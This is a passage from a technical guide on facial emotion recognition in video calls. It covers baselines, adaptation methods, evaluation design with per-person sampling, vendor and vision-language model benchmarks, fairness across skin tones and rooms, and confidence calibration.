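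The overall score is a poor guide for emotion recognition because it is designed to predict how well software will identify the person. Several of the separate measures also give higher scores to images that look like passport photos, with a neutral expression, a closed mouth, a plain background and no head covering. A caller laughing in front of a bookshelf would score lower on the first three, and a caller wearing a headscarf could score lower on the fourth, although the scarf hides none of the movements that the recogniser needs.

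*Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)*, from BSI, the German federal office that leads the project, describes how developers tested the image quality measures by discarding the lowest-scoring pictures and checking whether face recognition then made fewer errors. A minimum score chosen this way may be too strict or too lenient for emotion labels, so a developer has to repeat the test using errors in expression recognition.

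*Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) shows one way to reuse the tool. It took only the measures of how the camera captured the picture, such as lighting and sharpness, and checked whether each suited pictures of identity cards. For calls, a developer could keep those measures, except the one for a plain background, and add measures of head angle and hidden parts of the face.

The standard also assesses each picture separately, so it can't detect a frozen video. It includes a requirement for motion blur but no measure of it, although the sharpness score may detect some blur.

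### Subtracting a resting face

The software mistakes some people's resting faces for emotional expressions. *Psychometric challenges and proposed solutions when scoring facial emotion expression codes* notes that certified human coders compare an expression with the same person's neutral face, while software compares it with a database of other people's faces. Calibrating the software to each person's neutral face brings its comparison closer to the human coder's.

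Suppose the man at the kitchen table has naturally low eyebrows, and the recogniser scores his resting face 0.30 for a lowered brow on a scale from 0 to 1. The software stores that number and subtracts it from every later score, setting any negative result to zero. The table shows the scores for his resting face and for the same slight frown under three conditions. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Resting: raw score | Resting: corrected | Frowning: raw score | Frowning: corrected |
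|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the baseline recording | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| He leans in towards the low laptop | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A lamp casts a shadow across his brow | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The correction works in the first row. When he leans in, the lower viewing angle makes his brows look raised, so a real frown no longer shows after the software subtracts the old baseline. When he turns on the lamp, his resting face appears to frown. The baseline combines the effects of his face, position and lighting, so the software can't identify which of them has changed.

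Treating negative results as zero also hides signs that the baseline no longer fits. In the second row, his resting score is 0.20 below the baseline. A developer can keep the negative values internally and ask for a new recording if they persist.

FaceReader applies a similar correction to its emotion scores. Noldus gives the formula as max(0, A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the current score and C is the baseline. Dividing by 1 − C keeps the highest possible score at 1. With the numbers in the first row, the frown would score 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29. When it records the baseline from video, FaceReader analyses two seconds of footage and uses the frame that its face model fits best. That frame may not be the most relaxed one, and a caller told to look neutral may look tense.

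Noldus advises using a baseline only for people whose resting faces show a bias, because it can otherwise reduce accuracy. Users should first check whether changing the camera or lighting removes the bias. Owada and colleagues dealt with changing conditions by taking a new baseline from the start of every clip. A call tool could do the same at the start of every call, but that would mean assuming that people join with neutral faces, and many join with a greeting and a smile.

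When nobody can record a neutral face, FaceReader can also subtract the running average of all earlier scores, as Noldus explains. A caller who smiles steadily from the start, with a score of 0.60, soon has an average of 0.60 and a corrected score of zero. The average also adjusts slowly to changes. If a shadow adds 0.15 to the brow score halfway through a 30-minute call, the average has risen by only 0.075 by the end, so half of the error remains.

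A neutral-face baseline also does not correct for differences in how far people's faces move. *Embedded vs. Situated* (2026), a study of an augmented-reality system for facial exercises, recorded both a neutral face and each exercise at maximum effort, such as the widest possible smile. The system then expressed later movements as a share of that person's range. A 3 mm lip-corner movement is 30% of a 10 mm range but 60% of a 5 mm range. This method suits people who have chosen to train their faces, but few callers would record maximum-effort expressions before a work meeting.

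### Brightening a dark picture

Fixing the set-up before recording works better than editing the picture later. Noldus warns that changing the brightness or contrast of an existing recording has little or no effect on FaceReader's analysis. Such edits can't restore lost detail, and neither can a call program's low-light correction. Software that fills in missing detail based on other pictures can add a convincing crease that the person's face may not have.

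Another approach is to train a recogniser to read dark pictures directly. *LLDif* (Wang, Zhang and Sankaranarayana, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to remove noise step by step. The model works on the numbers that the recogniser extracts from a face, so it outputs an emotion label rather than a brighter image.

LLDif, a method designed for low light, labelled 82.3% of the pictures correctly on a darkened version of RAF-DB, a collection of faces from the internet, compared with 91.7% on the normal version. The best competing method, POSTER++, scored 80.8% and 92.2%. LLDif was therefore only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than POSTER++ on the darkened pictures, and still 9.4 points less accurate than it was on the normal ones.

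The researchers darkened the pictures in Adobe Lightroom, a photo editor, so the test images lacked much of the noise and blur of pictures taken in a dim room. LLDif is two years old, and newer models may do better.

### Adapting the model to one person

A developer could also use a recording of a caller's resting face to change the model itself. Sharafi, Ollivier and colleagues tested this in *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data* (2025), using a model that classifies expressions as pain or neutral. They adapted it separately to each of ten people, using only video of that person's neutral expression.

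Without adaptation, the model was right 68.6% of the time. Two existing adaptation methods lowered accuracy to 50.4% and 60.3%. A model that adapts only to neutral faces becomes biased towards "neutral" and misses more pain. The researchers' method also adapts to artificial pain expressions generated for each person, which raised accuracy to 80.2%. Training on labelled pictures of the same person, both neutral and in pain, reached 95.2%, but a call tool won't have labelled pictures of a caller's anger or confusion. The new method tended to do poorly on subtle expressions, particularly in older people.

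*Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports a larger gain on everyday video, with F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, rising from 20.5 to 54.5 out of 100. This result needs caution because the new method beats the unadapted model by exactly 33.96 points for all ten people, and each competing method's margin also doesn't vary from person to person. Separate measurements of ten people would not normally agree to two decimal places.

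### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation needs no recording in advance. The model updates during use from the unlabelled images it receives, usually in the hope that it will adapt to a new camera, room or group of people.

*Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, March 2026) tested eight such methods on three large picture collections: AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus. The collections differ in where the pictures came from, who appears in them and how people labelled them. The researchers trained a large network on one or two of the collections, then tested it on another with seven emotion labels. The network received the new pictures in batches of 16 and adjusted itself once per batch.

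Four of the methods illustrate the range of results:

- TENT adjusts a small set of the network's values to make its scores more decisive.
- T3A leaves the network alone but updates its reference pattern for each emotion, using the faces it labels most confidently.
- SHOT retrains the part of the network that extracts features, using its own guesses as labels, and encourages it to use all the labels.
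- CoTTA keeps retraining the whole network to agree with a slowly changing copy of itself.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for all nine tests on a different collection.

| Trained on → tested on | No adaptation | TENT | T3A | SHOT | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet → RAF-DB | 72.2 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| AffectNet → FERPlus | 58.8 | 60.1 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| RAF-DB → AffectNet | 49.5 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 56.5 | 45.1 |
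| RAF-DB → FERPlus | 74.5 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 60.3 | 71.1 |
| FERPlus → AffectNet | 41.8 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| FERPlus → RAF-DB | 81.0 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 67.1 | 73.7 |
| AffectNet and RAF-DB → FERPlus | 70.6 | 73.9 | 70.0 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| RAF-DB and FERPlus → AffectNet | 46.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| FERPlus and AffectNet → RAF-DB | 77.0 | 80.4 | 75.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 |

SHOT produced both the largest gain, 11.3 points, and the largest loss, 14.3 points. TENT helped in five of the nine tests, T3A in four and CoTTA in none. SAR gave almost the same results as TENT, while EATA, NOTE and RoTTA always changed accuracy by less than half a point.

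Turnbull and colleagues conclude that SHOT works best when the new collection is noisy. AffectNet is noisy, since its annotators agreed on only 60.7% of a sample. SHOT also encourages the network to use all the labels, which may affect the results. On RAF-DB's own test pictures, where the network had nothing new to adapt to, SHOT cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.7%. A caller's face may be neutral for most of an hour, so a method that spreads its answers across seven emotions could report feelings the face never showed.

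For each collection, even the best adapted model scored about 10 to 12 points below a network trained on that collection. A developer would therefore gain more from labelling pictures from real calls and training on them than from relying on the model to adapt by itself.

Some methods are also too slow for live use. On a data-centre graphics card, CoTTA raised the processing time from 125 milliseconds to almost seven seconds, while T3A raised it only to 127 milliseconds.

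These were still pictures of many people, whereas a call supplies thousands of nearly identical frames of one face. *FIESTA* (Honarmand, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptation on everyday video. Its method smooths the model's scores over time, then adjusts a few of the model's values to match the smoothed scores. This raised F1 from .325 to .350, while TENT lowered it to .269 and smoothing with changes to every layer lowered it to .300. Like averaging, smoothing helps with flickering labels but not with a steady error.

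During a call, nobody supplies correct labels, so the software can't check whether adapting has helped. A cautious developer would test the method on labelled recordings first and keep the original model as a fallback.

### Other people's rooms

Laboratory routines depend on a researcher being in the room. Noldus' *How to use FaceReader in the lab* describes marking the chair's position with floor stickers and requiring participants to keep their backs against the chair throughout. Someone joining a call from a kitchen won't take these steps or check a histogram of their own face.

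Noldus' *FaceReader Online* has much less demanding requirements for studies in people's homes. Participants should avoid strong light from behind or from one side, stay near the camera and not eat. Even these requirements would be hard to meet throughout a two-hour meeting over lunch. The service rates each recording by the share of frames it could analyse, which is close to a detection rate and doesn't show whether the labels are right.

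Good conditions also require equipment or control over the room. A caller in a shared bedroom may be unable to turn the desk towards the window, and a separate keyboard, a lamp and a newer webcam all cost money. People with darker skin may have to adjust the camera further to get an equally detailed picture.

A host who ranks callers by "engagement" is partly ranking their rooms and equipment. This could harm job applicants: when Bavarian reporters tested hiring software, darkening one woman's video alone changed her personality scores. An employer could give everyone the same webcam and lamp, but their rooms, faces and habits would still differ. Set-up advice can help callers who want better readings, but it doesn't make it fair to blame a caller for poor readings or compare them with someone in a better-lit office.

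### Faults and remedies

| Fault | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bright window behind the caller | Face the window or cover it, and set the exposure for the face | Later brightening can't restore detail that the camera lost |
| Dim room | A soft light in front of the face | Noise and blur if the caller can't add light |
| Shadows from a side or ceiling light | Cover side windows and add light from the front | Shadows move when the caller does |
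| Laptop below eye level | Raise it until the camera is just below the eyes | The angle still changes as the caller leans or nods |
| Head turned to a second monitor | Put the call window next to the camera | People naturally look away while they work and talk |
| Hand, mug or food in front of the face | Ask for a clear view if the caller has agreed to be measured | The software can't measure a hidden movement |
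| Resting face read as an emotion | A personal baseline, if better light or a better camera position doesn't help | The baseline fails when the position or light changes |
| Small or compressed picture | Analyse the picture on the caller's computer before sending it | A recogniser on the host's computer can't recover the lost detail |
| Model trained on unlike pictures | Train it on labelled pictures from real calls | Adapting during use may make the labels worse |
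| Callers in different rooms | Give them similar equipment, and don't rank them against each other | Other people's rooms stay outside the developer's control |
| Expression that doesn't match the feeling | No camera or software setting | A correctly read face can still give the wrong emotion |

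## Testing a recogniser on real home and office calls

To find out how well a recogniser works on everyday video calls, testers have to run it on real ones and compare its labels with labels from people. This takes more patience than expertise, but testers can easily get a score that is too high by accident.

### Writing down the claim

A testable claim about a recogniser specifies the callers, the output, the standard for a correct reading and the pass mark. The claim that a tool "understands emotions" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that, on one-to-one work calls between adults using their own laptops, the "frowning" label has a recall and a precision of at least 70% in every lighting condition tested, judged against the majority of three observers. Labels such as "confused" or "engaged" describe the caller's state of mind, so testing them also requires self-report.

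The tester should fix the pass mark before seeing any results. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Beyond aggregate scores*, did this for six small models that judge whether a driver's eyes are open. All six scored well on clean pictures, with F1 (the combined measure of precision and recall) between .957 and .979. But Florez-Zela also required each model to answer within a thirtieth of a second on a small onboard computer, and to catch at least half of the open eyes and half of the blinks under every kind of noise, blur and brightness change. Four models failed both requirements. The other two were fast enough but failed the detection requirement, so no model qualified, although ranking them by a weighted average would still have put one first.

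### Callers, rooms and recordings

The callers should resemble the tool's future users and call from their own rooms on their own devices. Lending everyone the same webcam removes variation that the test is supposed to measure. In *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark*, Zhao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show that recording in everyday places is practical, having collected about 2,700 clips of around 140 students in classrooms, libraries, laboratories and dormitories. A result from one setting may not carry over to another, so Ashida, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Applicability of Facial Video-Based Alertness Estimation Model*, tested an alertness model in both online and in-person classes.

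Ordinary calls include too few examples of some lighting conditions and camera angles. Perhaps only two of 20 callers sit in front of a window, and those two may differ from the rest in other ways. To address this, the test includes a short scripted part in which each caller repeats the same few minutes of listening and talking with the lamp on and off, the blind open and closed, and the laptop on the table and then on a pile of books. The tester can then compare the recogniser's results for the same caller in different conditions.

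For each recording, the tester notes the device, the camera's height relative to the eyes, the light on the face, any filter or virtual background, and the resolution and bitrate received. The tester also notes glasses, beards and headscarves. Saving both the camera picture and the picture the host receives is useful because they can lead to different labels.

Other people will walk into view during calls. In *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software*, the study of parents filmed at home, the researchers cut about a tenth of their footage because a second person was in view and FaceReader sometimes read that person's face instead. That was reasonable for their purpose, but someone testing a call tool should keep such footage, with everyone's consent, because the same problem will arise in use.

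Testers then need to report the detection rate and accuracy separately for each condition. Suppose a tool's overall accuracy is 78% in well-lit rooms and 46% in front of a window. If four fifths of the test frames come from well-lit rooms and the rest from in front of a window, the average is about 72%, which describes neither group of callers. Recruiting more people with well-lit rooms would raise that average without improving the tool.

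### Labels from observers and from callers

At least three observers should label each clip independently, without seeing the software's output. They need options for "none of these" and "can't tell", or they will have to label listening or chewing as an emotion. Clips of a few seconds work better than single frames, which can show a mouth halfway through a word.

A recogniser's score against human observers means less when the observers disagree with each other, and some measures overstate their agreement. The parent study measured the share of time on which two coders agreed that an expression was present or absent, and reports .95 for negative expressions. But negative expressions were rare, and two coders who each marked 4% of the time as negative, and never the same moments, would still agree 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be low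 in that case.

Self-report takes more effort. Interrupting a call changes it, and asking afterwards relies on memory. In *Evaluating Web-trained Facial Expression Recognition in Collaborative Problem-Solving*, Anindho, Venkatesha and Blanchard (2026) compromised by filming 27 students solving a problem in groups of three, then having each student watch the recording and report states such as curious, confused or frustrated. The students volunteered 129 reports and gave another 230 when prompted.

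The researchers ran six recognisers on the students' faces, including OpenFace 3.0, POSTER++ and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The most common output was "neutral", whatever the student had reported. Narrowing the time window around each report from five seconds either side to one second made no real difference for OpenFace 3.0, the program they used for this check.

Scores for how pleasant a face looked did no better. Anindho and colleagues report in their supplement that faces scored as most pleasant on average during moments of frustration, at 0.17, compared with −0.01 during moments of optimism. The frustration average came from only 19 reports, and scores varied by about 0.3 within each state, so the order means little. Still, these scores would not have helped a host spot a frustrated colleague.

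A test report should therefore score the tool against observers and against self-report separately.

### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 cases

In an invented example, a tester records 20 callers, labels 500 frames from each, and finds that the recogniser gets 70% of the 10,000 frames right. If the frames were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or about 0.46 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would be about 0.9 points.

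The 10,000 frames aren't independent. The man at the kitchen table has the same eyebrows, lamp and laptop in all 500 of his, so if the software misreads his resting face once, it will probably do so hundreds of times. Suppose the recogniser's accuracy varies between callers with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that it is around 55% for some people and 85% for others. With 20 callers, the standard error is then roughly 15/√20, or 3.4 points, and the margin is about 7 points either way. The accuracy for callers in general could easily be 64% or 76%. In this example, the 10,000 frames give about the same precision as 184 independent ones.

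Labelling twice as many frames from the same 20 callers barely reduces the standard error, from 3.38 to 3.37 points. Doubling the number of callers to 40 reduces it to 2.4 points. A margin of error of 3 points requires roughly 100 callers.

The margin is wider for smaller groups. If only five of the 20 callers have dark skin, their margin is almost 19 points, too wide to show whether the tool treats them fairly.

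The scripted part of the test compares each caller with themselves, which removes much of the variation between callers. If the drop from good to bad light varies between callers with a standard deviation of 8 points, testing 20 callers would estimate the average drop to within about 4 points. Testing 20 people in good light and 20 others in bad light would give a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

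The test report should give the number of frames showing each expression and the number of people who showed it, especially for rare expressions. If 4% of frames are negative, a sample of 500 will contain 20 negative frames on average, and some callers will have none.

A tester can find the margin of error without formulas by resampling. A computer draws 20 callers at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, recalculates the accuracy, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin. The computer has to draw whole people, as in Florez-Zela's resampling, because drawing single frames would again make the accuracy look more precise than it is.

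The same dependence can spoil the test itself. If a developer trains or adjusts a recogniser on some of the recordings, all of a person's frames must go into either the training set or the test set. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split puts the same moment in both sets, and the model scores well by memorising faces. This applies to choosing a confidence threshold as much as to training a network.

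Florez-Zela split 37 people into 26 for training, six for validation and five for the final test. No one appeared in more than one group, but the 9,377 test images came from only five people. On a different set of images, showing 14 people filmed in more natural conditions, the six models' F1 scores ranged from .21 to .78.

### Parents at home

The parent study is one of the few to compare FaceReader with human coding in ordinary homes. Its filming conditions were harder for the software than a video call, where the webcam stays still and points roughly at the caller. The camera that filmed each parent was on the baby's head, so it moved whenever the baby did, and some parents wore their own headcam so low that it covered their eyebrows.

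The study used 65 videos, averaging about seven minutes, of parents feeding or playing with their babies. Its 90,253 scored frames came from only 27 people, 13 fathers and 14 mothers. A human coder could see the parent's face for 43% of the fathers' footage and 52% of the mothers'. FaceReader found a face in 25.2% of that time for fathers and 24.6% for mothers.

The next table shows how often the coder's and the software's labels matched when both found a face. The percentages come from the study's counts of matches and mismatches.

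| Coder's label | Share of frames | FaceReader agreed | FaceReader gave "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 66% | 66% |
| Neutral | 62% | 1% | 92% |
| Negative | 4% | 6% | 91% |
| Surprise | 3% | 21% | 70% |

Overall, FaceReader and the coder agreed on about 22% of these frames. A program that labelled every face "neutral" would have agreed with the coder on 62%. If missed faces count as failures, FaceReader matched the coder on only about 5% of visible faces.

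In the table, however, FaceReader called neutral faces positive more often than it did positive faces, and it is hard to think of a property of faces or cameras that would cause this. There may be a mix-up in the data or the table, so the detection rate is the more trustworthy result.

The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to predict the coder's label from FaceReader's eight emotion scores. They trained it on all but one parent, tested it on that parent, and repeated this for each parent. The paper reports a sensitivity (recall) of .81 for surprise, but this doesn't fit its other figures. Surprise made up about 3% of the frames. If the model recognised 81% of those and correctly rejected 34% of the rest, as printed, its accuracy would be about 35%, but the paper gives 80%. Swapping the sensitivity and specificity columns makes the figures fit for surprise and the other three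 expressions.

With the columns swapped, the retrained model correctly identified 76% of neutral frames, 60% of positive ones, 51% of negative ones and 34% of surprised ones. FaceReader's scores therefore contained some information about neutral and positive faces that its own labels had obscured, and labelled recordings from the same setting helped to recover it. The model labelled 51% of negative frames as negative, but also 46% of all the others, so the recordings helped to recover almost no information about negative expressions.

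### Students in front of laptops

Research in schools comes closer to a video call, because students often sit at laptops. *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings* (Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, EmoNet and HSEmotion, in three learning settings. It found that camera angle, lighting, resolution and skin tone significantly changed the models' estimates of students' emotions.

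The same group at Vanderbilt University measured the size of the effects in a follow-up, *Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?* (Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026). They added the commercial program iMotions and used video of 69 students aged 11 to 18. Two of the settings used laptop cameras, and in the third, students moved around a room with four cameras. The researchers assembled 7,430 pairs of pictures, each differing in one factor, and measured how much each model's reading changed within a pair.

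They give the effects as Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by the spread of the values. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Factor | Pairs | Cohen's d, average of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1,680 | 1.07 |
| Camera angle | 1,800 | 1.04 |
| Skin tone | 2,400 | 0.92 |
| Resolution | 1,550 | 0.76 |

These effects look large, and they fit the tests on artificially altered portraits. But the measure uses only the size of each shift, so +0.2 and −0.2 both count as 0.2. If d compares these sizes with no shift at all, a model whose readings varied at random would get a d of about 1.3. The poster doesn't define the comparison, so its values show that the readings moved, but not that bad light moved them consistently in one direction. Testers should report the average signed shift as well as the average size.

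The errors by skin tone are easier to interpret. The group sorted students by Fitzpatrick type, a six-step scale of how skin reacts to sun. The average error in pleasantness, on scales that normally run from −1 to 1, rose from 0.18 for the lightest type to 0.23 for the darkest with EmoNet, from 0.21 to 0.26 with HSEmotion and from 0.24 to 0.31 with iMotions. The error rose at every step for all three models and was about a quarter to a third higher for the darkest skin than for the lightest. But with 69 students spread over six types, each group averages fewer than 12 people, so one or two unusual faces could change a group's figure.

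Retraining part of a model on varied classroom pictures halved the gap between the lightest and darkest types, from 0.06 to 0.03.

### A maker tests its own product

iMotions had the highest error of the three programs in the Vanderbilt test. The company's own comparison, dated February 2026, gives a much better impression. Bishay (2026), in *Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale*, compared AFFDEX 2.0, the commercial toolkit for scoring facial movements, with two free ones, OpenFace 2.0 and LibreFace. The test used 7,805 videos, about 10.5 million frames, of people around the world watching advertisements over the internet. Trained coders had marked the action units by hand.

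AFFDEX and OpenFace found a face in about 95% of frames, and LibreFace in 83%. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the movements. This is the average of a program's accuracy on frames with the movement and its accuracy on frames without it, so guessing scores .50.

| Movement | LibreFace | OpenFace 2.0 | AFFDEX 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner brow raised | .654 | .658 | .663 |
| Brow lowered | .706 | .668 | .789 |
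| Eyelids tightened | .592 | .607 | .675 |
| Lip corners lowered | .595 | .600 | .720 |
| Smile | .665 | .839 | .879 |
| Average of all movements tested | .624 | .668 | .753 |

AFFDEX ranks first on nearly every measure, and there is no particular reason to think anyone faked the results, but its maker chose the test. The videos came from the kind of advertising research that AFFDEX serves, and Affectiva, the company that developed AFFDEX, had already released some of them in public datasets. The report doesn't establish that the people in the test were absent from AFFDEX's training data. It also compares AFFDEX with OpenFace 2.0, although OpenFace 3.0 came out in 2025.

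The accuracy figures cover only frames in which all three programs found a face. At least 17% of frames therefore dropped out, probably including many of the darkest and most awkwardly angled ones. This makes all three programs look more accurate than they are. LibreFace benefits most because the faces it missed don't count as errors.

The comparison is still somewhat useful. A maker wants its product to look good, so the weaknesses it reports are probably real. For example, AFFDEX scored only .663 on mostly frontal faces for a raised inner brow, one of the movements that the usual rules link to sadness.

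The report also gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random frame with a movement gets a higher score than a random frame without it. AFFDEX averages .907 on this measure, much higher than its balanced accuracy of .753. Its scores rank frames well, but the 50% cut-off used in the comparison is a poor threshold for deciding whether a movement is present. A developer with labelled calls could choose a better cut-off for each movement.

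The two tests are compatible because they measured different things in different settings. Bishay scored facial movements in people watching a screen, while Sadashiva and colleagues scored pleasantness and excitement in teenagers working together, some of them standing. A buyer should give more weight to whichever test more closely resembles their calls, and the most weight to a test they run themselves.

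### Specialised models away from home

Researchers usually train and test a model on different parts of the same picture collection. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) tested models on collections they had not been trained on. They trained three specialised models, POSTER++, DAN and DMUE, separately on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW. All three collections contain faces in uncontrolled conditions and use seven labels. The table shows the results for POSTER++, the best of the three models, giving accuracy in per cent and F1 (averaged over the labels, out of 100) in brackets.

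| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67 (67) | 75 (63) | 54 (39) |
| RAF-DB | 49 (47) | 92 (87) | 52 (39) |
| ExpW | 42 (36) | 77 (59) | 73 (50) |

The model that scored 92% on its own collection gets about half of the pictures right on either of the other two. Averaged over all the combinations, each of the three models scored between 16 and 19 points lower on collections other than its own.

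Testing a model on a new dataset doesn't always lower its accuracy. POSTER++ trained on AffectNet did better on RAF-DB than on AffectNet, because RAF-DB is easier. Accuracy therefore depends on the test pictures as much as on the model.

The bracketed figures are lower mainly because of rare labels. On ExpW, POSTER++ gets 73% of pictures right but has an F1 of only 50, because most of the faces are happy or neutral and the model is weak on other expressions.

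Some of the loss comes from the labels, not the pictures. Jamróz and colleagues point out that each collection's annotators followed their own conventions. One group may label an expression "surprise" that another would label "fear", and better lighting or cameras won't resolve that disagreement. A test on calls has the same problem if its observers use the labels differently from the people who labelled the training pictures.

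### Vision-language models

General vision-language models don't need training on a particular collection of pictures, so they might work better on unfamiliar ones. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of these models on 11,072 pictures from four collections, having them choose from a list of emotions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 61.6% right.

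Its results varied between collections, from 73% on RAF-DB to 47% on SFEW 2.0, a set of film stills. They also varied between emotions, from 82 for happiness to 60 for sadness, 49 for anger and 9 for contempt, on what appears to be an F1 scale out of 100.

These results are poor compared with those of specialised models tested on the collection they were trained on, but about level with those of specialised models tested on other collections. On RAF-DB, the best vision-language model got 79%, while POSTER++ got 75% or 77% after training on a different collection. On AffectNet, the best vision-language model got 51% and POSTER++, again trained on a different collection, got 42% or 49%, although the vision-language models had eight labels to choose from and POSTER++ had seven. The second comparison is the relevant one because video-call tools analyse faces from outside the collection they were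 trained on.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both did very badly, scoring below 25%. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the errors to blurry faces, where the models could not extract enough detail and defaulted to "neutral". That would be a serious weakness with compressed video.

Blur alone is unlikely to explain these results, however. GPT-4o's 12.7% on AffectNet is close to what a program would get by answering "neutral" every time, yet the other models classified many of the same pictures correctly. In the study of visible teeth, a model from the same family did far better on AffectNet. A fault in how the pictures were sent to the two models, or a built-in tendency to avoid labelling people's emotions, would explain the result at least as well. A developer who sees "neutral" everywhere should check for both before blaming the camera. The benchmark is a year old, and newer models may do better.

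A developer's prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (October 2026) reanalysed a benchmark in which four psychology experts had rated faces for 40 emotions, each from 0 to 7. The original conclusion was that vision-language models were barely better than guessing. But one of the prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that recognised three had to make up the other 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −.001 with that prompt and .432 with another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

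Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven smaller models one yes-or-no question per emotion, such as whether the face expresses anger, and used the probability each model gave to "yes" instead of its written answer. On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, the models' average agreement with an individual expert rose from .425 to .553. Agreement between two experts was only .468, and all eleven models now exceeded it.

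Beating a single expert is less impressive than it sounds, because individual experts have their own quirks and two of them disagree with each other more than either disagrees with a sensible average. A model that comes close to that average will beat a single expert without beating a panel. Only one of the eleven models did significantly better than the averaged ratings of three experts, which scored .563, and six did significantly worse. On anger alone, the models' average was slightly below the agreement between two experts.

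The method also used some of the experts' ratings to convert the probabilities to the 0-to-7 scale. Without that step, the models averaged .415 and only two significantly exceeded expert agreement. A developer who wants the higher figure on video calls would first need expert ratings of video calls.

The 2,500 faces were also synthetic, each a cropped portrait of one face made by an image generator. The images contain no sensor noise from low light and no compression from a bad connection, and none shows someone who had just been talking. The labels can't be compared with self-report because the faces don't belong to real people.

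The researchers also tested the new way of asking on 2,052 real photographs of 171 people posing six expressions. It raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points on average, and the gain disappeared when they left out the neutral faces. The method remains untested on spontaneous expressions on real faces.

The four experts agreed no better than chance about "interest" (−.08, on a scale where 0 is chance), which is probably the closest of the 40 emotions to what a call host wants to know. This is a reason to be cautious about selling engagement scores.

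## Deciding when the software should give no answer

A test on real calls measures how often a recogniser is wrong overall. During a call, nobody checks the labels, so the software needs a way to identify which ones to withhold. Engineers use the term "abstention" for giving no label when an error is too likely.

### What a confidence score leaves out

The simplest rule is to hide every label with a confidence score below a fixed value, such as 80%. This catches some errors, but the score only ranks the labels on the program's list and doesn't measure whether the picture was good enough to read an expression from.

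A network computes a raw score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into confidences that add up to 100%. Each label's confidence is exp(its raw score) divided by the sum of exp(raw score) over all the labels, so only the differences between raw scores matter. If "happy" gets a raw score of 9 and the other six labels get 5 each, "happy" has a confidence of 90%. If the next frame is almost black and matches no label well, "happy" might get −5 and the others −9, but its confidence would still be 90%.

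Vendors also mean different things by the score. In the documentation that Yang and colleagues compared, Amazon and Face++ called it confidence, Baidu and Affectiva called it probability, and Azure called it intensity. An intensity of 0.8 might describe a broad smile rather than an 80% chance that the label is right. The score can also stay high as the picture gets worse, as it did when heavy compression changed 42% of POSTER++'s labels.

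### Making 80% mean 80%

Confidence calibration adjusts the scores so that labels given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To check this, a tester sorts labelled frames into bands by confidence and compares each band's mean confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of frames in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

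Here n_b is the number of frames in band b, and N is the total. The table uses invented results for 1,000 frames.

| Confidence band | Frames | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of frames × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 200 | 50% | 45% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 60 to 80% | 300 | 70% | 55% | 15 | 4.5 |
| Above 80% | 500 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 10.0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 15.5 percentage points. A host who trusted only the labels above 80% would expect one in ten to be wrong, but three in ten are.

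Real errors can be larger. *UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors of 22 to 30 points on facial expressions for three general models that accept pictures, sound and text. The paper's own emotion model had an error of 3.9 points, but its test pictures came from four collections that also supplied training pictures, so the figure may not hold on calls. A second pass through the training data lowered the model's average accuracy by less than a point but raised its average calibration error from 4.7 to 10.5 points.

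The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, the temperature, before softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the shares closer together. If two labels' raw scores differ by 2, the leading label gets 88% at a temperature of 1 and 68% at 2.7. The labels stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. In *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026), a temperature of about 2.7 cut an emotion classifier's calibration error from roughly 20 points to 2 on test recordings from the same collection.

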